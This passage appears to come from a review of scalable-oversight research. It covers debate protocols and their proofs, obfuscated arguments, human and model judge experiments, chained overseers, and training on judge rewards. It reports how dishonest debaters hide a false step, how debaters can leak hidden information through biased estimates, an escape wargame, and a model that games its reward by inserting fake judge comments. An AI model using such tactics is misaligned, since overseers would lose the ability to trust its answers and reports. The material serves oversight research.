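The main difficulty is finding notes that people can use. Nobody can improve a text through the small numerical adjustments that train a model. The notes might also be too long for anyone to read, though amplification or debate could help people find the relevant parts. Different parts of the notes may interact, so people can't always judge how plausible each one is on its own.

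Some knowledge may not fit into words. As an alternative, the essay suggests letting z include a neural network whose parts are labelled with what they detect. A blind person could then identify huskies from the parts labelled "fluffy coat" and "pointed ears", without working through an image pixel by pixel. But the search could also attach the label "husky" to a part that detects snow, and people would have to notice that ears and fur don't affect that part. The essay reports no experiments and calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

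### Specialists who can rule answers out

Some tasks call for knowledge from several fields and are hard to split into steps. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the supervision of these tasks among specialists without dividing the question. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease. Each possible answer has its own specialist. The researchers pick an answer at random and ask its specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out that answer.

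The researchers can estimate a model's accuracy from the ruled-out options alone. With K options, a wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one the specialist ruled out. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70 percent. This estimate is less precise than one from correct labels. To match the precision of n correct labels, researchers need

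n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out options. That is about 390 for every 100 correct labels in this example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, it is 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical abstracts, which a model had to sort by type of disease, and on Japanese financial reports, which it had to sort into 16 industries:

| Material | Accuracy from correct labels | From ruled-out options | From both |
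|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Financial reports, 3,269 samples | 21.7% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| Financial reports, 496 samples | 19.4% | 10.8% | 18.0% |

The medical estimates agree well. The smallest set shows that ruled-out options can be unreliable when there are many options and few samples. The group also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for ways to combine model calls. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

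No specialists took part, because the researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers from labels they already had. Real specialists may be unsure, or their fields may overlap. The method doesn't need the first premise, since no model assists the specialists. But it needs a list of possible answers and someone qualified to reject each one. Transit specialists tend to know about one aspect of every design, so an acoustics expert can say that the trams would be loud, but that doesn't rule out the tram line.

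## Arguments too long to check, and what the proofs guarantee

Debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues supported this assumption with a comparison from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work through alone.

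### What a fast judge can settle

The comparison replaces the judge with a program H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. How hard a problem H can settle depends on how many statements it hears first:

| What H hears | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question q | H(q) says yes | P |
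| One statement x | Some x makes H(q, x) say yes | NP |
| A statement x and a reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes for every y | Σ₂P |
| A longer exchange for longer questions | Some x₀, for every x₁, for some x₂ and so on, makes H say yes | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that it is larger than P, but almost all researchers expect it to be much larger.

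Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. The first debater, Alice, gives a total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, she must also be wrong about at least one of the halves, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. After 100 rounds, the judge has done some addition and subtraction and tested one number for primality.

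A recursive tree of helpers has similar power. To evaluate the last row of the table when each statement is a 0 or a 1, the person at the top asks one helper about each possible first statement and answers yes if either helper does. Each of those helpers asks two more about the possible replies and answers yes only if both do. With 50 statements, the tree has about 10¹⁵ helpers at the bottom, although nobody asks more than two questions. A computer can evaluate such a tree one branch at a time, storing only the current path, so a tree of polynomial depth can't solve anything outside PSPACE. A debate follows one path through the tree and relies on the debaters to choose the right one.

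Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it does not show whether training would find perfect play. The assumption about computing power matters in the prime-counting example because Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and he may be no better at counting primes than she is.

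### A flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people were the debaters and judges. The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tactics. When debaters gave vague answers, for example, the researchers made them state separate claims that the opponent could attack. When a debater used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

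After every change, a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which no participant can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number.

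The same trick works with more pieces. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, exactly one of which is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048. If the dishonest debater divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor, 999 of the claims are true. An honest debater who picks a range at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false claim. Even that range is too large to search, so the dishonest debater divides it into another 1,000, and the chance of picking the range with the factor both times is one in a million.

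A debater can use the same method to defend a false claim F that has nothing to do with prime numbers. The debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can defend each of them in the same way, using further uncertain statements. Each round doubles the number of claims, but only one is false. Ten rounds produce a 1,024-step argument with a single false step.

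In ordinary language, the debater looks for supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After making enough of these claims, the debater will usually have several false ones to build on, each of which sounds like something an honest person would say.

### Why an honest argument can look the same

An honest argument may also take 1,000 steps and need all of them to be correct. The opponent can then say, as the honest debater did, that there must be a mistake somewhere but it is impossible to tell where. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step in the honest argument and nearly every step in the dishonest one is correct.

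Suppose a judge thinks a thousand-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If the judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong, they should be 50.25 percent confident that the argument is sound. To reach 90 percent, they would have to check 889 steps.

For RSA-2048, an honest debater might persuade the judge that searching for factors is much harder than following the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more than failing to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. The honest physics arguments had around 30 steps with less than half written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a step to side with the honest debater.

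A reader suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument was suspicious. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend. For instance, someone who has worked through many physics problems may just feel that one approach is messy. The researchers had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws. Their examples therefore show that people can build such arguments, but not how often trained models would.

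The problem greatly weakens the original theorem. If the debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, for which a debater can write out a complete proof that a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify. Experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something even when they can't write out such a proof for a layperson in a reasonable time.

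### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but doesn't reveal how it works. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of the argument rather than splitting it, and includes a prediction of each human judgement the argument depends on. The other debater reads everything and may dispute one step, and the judge checks only that step.

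Complexity theorists already knew that a fast judge can check a single untrusted prover's claims about any problem in PSPACE. That result requires a mathematically exact problem, and it fails when the reasoning consults a black box. Adding a second debater makes efficient checking possible again.

The protocol assumes that careful people could judge each step of the reasoning and that the debater can write every step down. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs computing time that grows in proportion to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For example, a model could draft a very long contract, and a person would need to check only a small, fixed number of sentences.

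This deals with both versions of the 1,000-step argument. If people can judge each step, the honest debater can check all 1,000 and point to the false one. If the steps are ranges of possible factors, the dishonest debater has to justify every range, which would take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions if each number is tried in turn. The honest debater's test showing that RSA-2048 has factors takes only a few thousand multiplications.

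A fixed number of judgements can still be large. Because people's judgements vary, another version has the debater predict the probability of each judgement, and the judge tests a disputed prediction by sampling. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate this version with a sample of

192 · d² · log 100

where d is 150 times a number K that limits how strongly errors in the judgements can affect the final answer. If K is 1, one disputed judgement takes about 20 million samples. The constants in such proofs are usually generous, so far fewer might be enough in practice.

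The length of the argument is a more serious obstacle. A model may have learned to reason in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, each of which takes 1,000 simpler steps to justify. The debater then has to write out a million steps. Researchers went back to splitting the argument because that would have needed only about 2,000.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

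Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice offers 1,000 ranges and one contains a factor, he can give each claim a probability of 99.9 percent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins.

A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If all 1,000 of her steps are correct and her conclusion needs every one, he can give each step a 99.9 percent chance of being correct and insist that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is only a tenth of a percentage point too low, so she has almost no error to point to in any one step.

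The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect whether the main claim is true. An honest prover who finds one stable way to split a problem into subproblems she can solve beats any estimator. An honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation beats a dishonest prover on average, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments in order to avoid accepting false ones.

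The guarantee against dishonest provers also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed, which isn't true in real training, where both models keep changing. The proof needs this assumption because it constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Game theorists call this kind of solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

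The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Three researchers found and repaired the error, then joined as authors. A mistake in a definition can therefore undermine a safety guarantee even when the protocol sounds reasonable.

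### Ruling out fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), Alice states whether each subclaim is true or false. Bob wins at once if he shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims being right. If he can't, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument. They repeat this for a fixed number of levels, and a person judges the last subclaim.

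Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her, and counts on a majority vote to settle it. The more papers she says are on her side, the more of them she must be lying about if she is wrong:

| Alice's argument | False subclaims needed to reverse it | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps that must all be true | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
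| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 of 66 | 26% |

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In these cases ρ is one divided by the chance in the last column, or 1,000 for the first argument and about 4 for the last. Alice loses if her argument's ρ exceeds a limit set by the researchers.

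If Alice gives a wrong answer and the debate goes d levels deep, she loses with probability at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If ρ is 4, each debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 debates catch it 95 percent of the time. If Alice instead uses 1,000 steps at each of the three levels, all of which must be true, one debate may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of catching a wrong answer.

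As before, an honest Alice needs subproblems she can solve and an argument that isn't too fragile. But honesty is now a dominant strategy, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, while prover-estimator debate protects against dishonest provers only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. For a three-level tree with ρ of at least 4 at every point, a checker that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 human judgements. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to know something about how people judge. The strongest version of this would be reading the code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible, but they hope a weaker assumption might help.

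Some problems may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) studies checks on a single prover whose reasoning consults a black box. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's method works when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or when the judgements follow a certain kind of algebraic formula. People's judgements are unlikely to follow such a formula, but the first condition is similar to the one for debate. If a result survives errors in 10 percent of the judgements, a prover who lies about the result must misreport more than 10 percent of them, and random checks will soon find a false one.

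### Honest play that steers the judge

These theorems guarantee a correct verdict but don't control what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which a debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. In the transit case, a model could win an honest argument for bus lanes while choosing facts that make a particular tram manufacturer look bad.

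They studied this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where a debater states probabilities. The opponent has to tolerate small inaccuracies, because honest estimates vary too. A debater can therefore shift every estimate slightly in a direction that depends on some hidden fact and still win about as often. Each estimate reveals little, but the information can add up over a long debate.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also challenge a pattern of small deviations across many steps. A persistent bias then becomes detectable even if each estimate looks acceptable on its own, though the judge has to check more material.

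The proofs measure how much information the record of the debate contains. They don't show that the record would change a judge's beliefs, and no people took part. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the guarantees about verdicts, but a developer couldn't use those guarantees to claim that long exchanges with a persuasive model are harmless.

### Whether training finds the winning strategy

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theorists have been measuring the wrong thing, because an honest winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. They also doubt that any AI will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and expect its advantage over people to come mainly from what it has learned about the world. They therefore ask how many wrong answers the debaters give while still learning how the judge decides.

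In one example, a question has two possible answers, and the proposer can open with either of two arguments. The judge always gives the correct verdict after the first argument but accepts whatever the opponent says after the second. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which and changes its approach only when it loses. If the opponent always agrees with it, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, in which case it never loses and so repeats the mistake forever.

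By the usual standard, such an opponent is playing optimally, even though it sounds useless, because in the worst case an opponent loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses an opponent could have avoided. The best opponent then always disagrees, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

In another example, opposing debaters who follow this corrected standard can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring training with cooperation. But they define cooperating debaters as ones that share the goal of making few mistakes, and alignment researchers are still trying to find out whether training can give models such a goal. Irving and colleagues made the debaters compete because two models rewarded together could agree on a lie.

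The result about the judge's errors is more troubling. In ordinary learning of this kind, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run, but in debate the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge. If d is 10, each misjudged debate could add about ten wrong answers, up to a constant factor.

These examples are artificial, so they show what can go wrong and not what usually goes wrong. But the guarantees for debate are just as theoretical, and they mostly apply when the models have already learned to debate well and the judge is right about the final step.

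### What carries over to amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments might be an important limit on amplification too. According to a reply in the discussion of their post, the equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. Someone looking at the result can't always tell whether the split was good without working through the whole tree.

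The process can produce a false answer without any dishonesty. Suppose a person divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and asks copies of a model whether each range contains a factor, and the model always answers no. It is right 99.9 percent of the time, so it would score very well on tests of subquestions. But the person concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns that false answer.

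The danger is greater when a model learns from approval than from imitation, because approval rewards any argument that the judges can't fault.

Probabilities would help in both cases. If each copy gives a 0.1 percent chance that its range contains a factor, the person can see that these chances add up to 100 percent and that the answers don't support the conclusion. That prevents the mistake but leaves the question unanswered, so the person has to find a different way to split it.

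Li and colleagues' test of sensitivity could help with choosing one. In the transit example, bus lanes cost $2.44 billion, $110 million less than the tram. Suppose the bus estimate adds up 1,000 equal items, and no item can be wrong by more than its own size. At least 46 items would have to be wrong to reverse the comparison, and 100 random checks would find at least one of them about 99 percent of the time. But if the tram's safety depends on all 1,000 parts of its signalling system working, a single faulty part could make it unsafe, and 100 random checks would find that part only 10 percent of the time.

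## How well weaker judges do in debate experiments

Researchers can test debate by having strong models argue over questions with known answers and counting how often a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the right answer. Most experiments offer two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The debaters need an advantage over the judge in either information or skill. In a hidden-text experiment, they can read and quote from a story or article that the judge can't see. In a skill-gap experiment, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at mathematics, programming or science. The skill gap is closer to the problem that debate is meant to solve, since planners could read every document about a transit design and still be unable to judge it.

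Researchers compare debate with simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers without help. In another, called consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 percent. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it considers correct, so a judge who always believed it would match the model's accuracy.

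### Early results

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge arguments about texts they had not read. When other people did the arguing, judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy, against an estimated ceiling of 92.5 percent. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78 percent with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, so as a lone consultant it misled fewer judges than human consultants did.

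In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent. Part of this gain probably came from details of the text that judges could learn only from the quotations.

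In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap between debaters and judges, using four models as judges on nine tasks of 128 questions each. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge alone, but not a judge who could read the article. On tasks without hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

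The same experiments showed a danger in relying on one adviser. When the consultant could choose its answer, judges believed it as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice in debates where one model chose its side.

### A chain of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

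1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point advantage raises that chance to 91 percent. Up to 14 language models played four games against each other, and each model received separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' replies.

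In the debate game, two models argued over each question for three rounds, with 20 questions from each of four collections. Judges with higher general ratings usually did better. More capable debaters were no more successful against the judge. The group expected this because the two debaters work against each other.

They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. A chain helps only when overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and a point of general ability is worth a point in the game to both sides. If overseeing is easy enough to give an overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step succeeds half the time,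 two steps 83 percent of the time, five steps 88 percent and ten steps 85 percent. Without that advantage, one step succeeds about 1 percent of the time and two steps 0.8 percent.

These are the group's estimates for a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
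| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

On this estimate, debate across a 400-point gap works barely better than guessing. A judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, while a random player in the other three games almost never wins. This difference helps make debate appear far ahead, and later researchers have cited it as the most successful of the four.

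Engels and colleagues based their calculation on lines fitted to the results of single games and did not run the chain itself. They assumed that the steps were independent and that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once someone has overseen it successfully. Spotting a model's backdoor doesn't make the model trustworthy, so they were assuming much of the fourth premise.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

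*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the best results from experiments without hidden text. It tests debate as a way to produce reward labels. A proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither model has to defend something it considers false. The baseline was open consultancy, which is harder to beat than assigned consultancy.

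The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly even if most solutions were correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
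| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message, so a developer who wants labels could stop after one critique.

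Elasky and colleagues found that two things distinguished the successful pairings. The critic was better at recognising wrong solutions than a judge who had seen only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and having a critic made the judge less careful. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was a critic. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the debaters had told it. With only five pairings, the researchers could not rule out that debate simply works better with more capable models.

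### Models that try to agree

Debate did much worse in a comparison by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its original answer. In their alternative, disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific claim they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

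| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two consultants argued separately | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| By always trusting the more accurate model | 64.6% |

On average, judges who saw the debates did no better than if they had picked at random between the two models' answers. One of the models was always right, so picking at random would score 50 percent. Having only two answers to choose from therefore explains debate's apparent 30-point gain in judge accuracy. Disagreement resolution did better, though still slightly worse than always trusting the more accurate model, which a judge may not be able to identify in advance.

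The judge also did very little to resolve disagreements. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on all but two. The accuracy figures imply that the models agreed on a wrong answer for roughly a third of the questions. Competition between debaters is meant to prevent them from agreeing on wrong answers, but here they did so without being told to deceive.

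Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if one model tried to mislead the other. They found that the advantage depended on a weak judge. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than disagreement resolution.

### People and models as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested whether debate corrects people's existing beliefs by having them judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

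In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

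The rise after debate was statistically significant, but each of the five conditions had only about 100 people, so each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The final 57.6 percent is therefore not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised final accuracy to 65.3 percent.

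The same debates affected model judges in different ways:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The contrast in the paper's title refers to improvement rather than final accuracy. Three of these models still finished more than 20 points above the people, probably because they had learned the facts in training, which also left them less to gain from a debate. Carro and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which they told models to start from a true or a false belief. In these tests, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent but left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 51 percent. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if the argument was good enough, so a judge that kept its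 belief may only have been following the instruction to start from it.

Discussion among model judges helped only when the models differed. When panels of seven judges drawn from several models discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. For panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These results fit the earlier finding that copies of one model can't reliably correct each other's mistakes.

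People may do badly with a single adviser because false arguments also persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if the listener began with low confidence. People already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. But 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong, so confidence is a poor sign that someone will be hard to mislead.

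### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between results comes from the choice of baseline. An assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so debate can beat consultancy just by misleading the judge less often. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this made consultancy a weak comparison. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, debate scored much higher than the judge alone but did not beat two separate consultants.

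The baseline can't explain the large gains that Elasky and colleagues found, since they compared debate with a consultant who chose its own answer. The task may explain more, because a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. An expert-level science question may depend on a fact that the judge can't check. Debate also helps when a text is hidden from the judge, who can similarly rely on a genuine quotation.

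The two experiments also used different judges. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Elasky and colleagues' judges included Qwen3-4B, which is similarly small and was one of the two judges that gained nothing. Neither group tried the other's judges on its own questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the task and how much from the judge.

A judge may need to be weak enough to benefit from a debate but able enough to follow it. When no text was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found only small gains, all among judges that were weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater's level and Gemma-3-4B too far below it. People were presumably further behind the debater on these topics than most of the models were, yet they improved, so ability can't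 be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that models get little practice at judging arguments, because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly.

### How accurate a training signal has to be

Beating a baseline by 10 points shows that debate is the better of two methods. It doesn't show that either is good enough to train on. Suppose developers reward every answer the judge approves, the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and only one in ten of the model's answers is right:

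| Judge's accuracy | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

A judge as accurate as the people in the COVID-19 debates would give about four-fifths of its rewards to wrong answers. Judges need to be most accurate on questions the model rarely gets right, which are also where new training would be most useful.

A judge's random mistakes do less harm than you might expect from the table, because right answers still earn more on average. Consistent mistakes are worse, as with flawed labels. Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of ordinary wrong ones, but 95 percent of wrong answers that use a particular trick. If one answer in a thousand uses the trick, the judge will still be about 90 percent accurate in tests. But answers that use the trick earn the highest average reward, so training will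 favour the trick until most answers use it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

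When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on verified answers reached 77.3 percent.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long replies, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. In a separate test with a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed it. Letting the first model reply helped, bringing its accuracy close to that of a model trained with the stronger judge and no reply. The weakened judge started out less reliable than the stronger one, but its reliability fell at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than the judge's initial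 accuracy. An experiment that tests judges once, without training anything against them, can't measure the rate.

Stronger evidence would be a limit on how often the judge accepts a false claim, whatever the model says. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model claiming that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it without error, they will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, however the model words its claim. Nobody has a comparable limit for a person judging a transit design.

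Without such a limit, developers have to notice when the judge stops being reliable. Kenton and colleagues could do this because they had the correct answer to every problem. A developer training a model to design transit systems would have no correct answers to check against and would see only that the reward was rising.

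## Amplification in the training of current models

Developers avoid much of this problem by training on tasks that a program can check. On such tasks, a model can spend extra computation looking for a better answer, and its developer can then train it on the answers it finds. Some developers call this amplification and distillation. In the 2018 scheme, however, a person decided how to split a question and coordinated copies of the model to answer it. Most current versions have no such person and rely on a program to check answers instead.

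### Search, selection and training

A model can spend more computation on a question by reasoning at greater length, by checking and revising its work, or by making many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If a program can recognise the successful attempt, the developer can train the model on it, and the next version should need fewer attempts.

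Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, ran this loop with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. They used three kinds of planning puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing rovers on Mars, and pushing boxes around a walled grid. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model attempts 1,000 puzzles of one kind, some easy and some hard.
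2. A program discards every attempt whose plan doesn't work.
3. The researchers add the successful attempts to those from earlier rounds and keep the shortest plan for each puzzle.
4. The model trains on this collection, including the written reasoning, and becomes the next generation.

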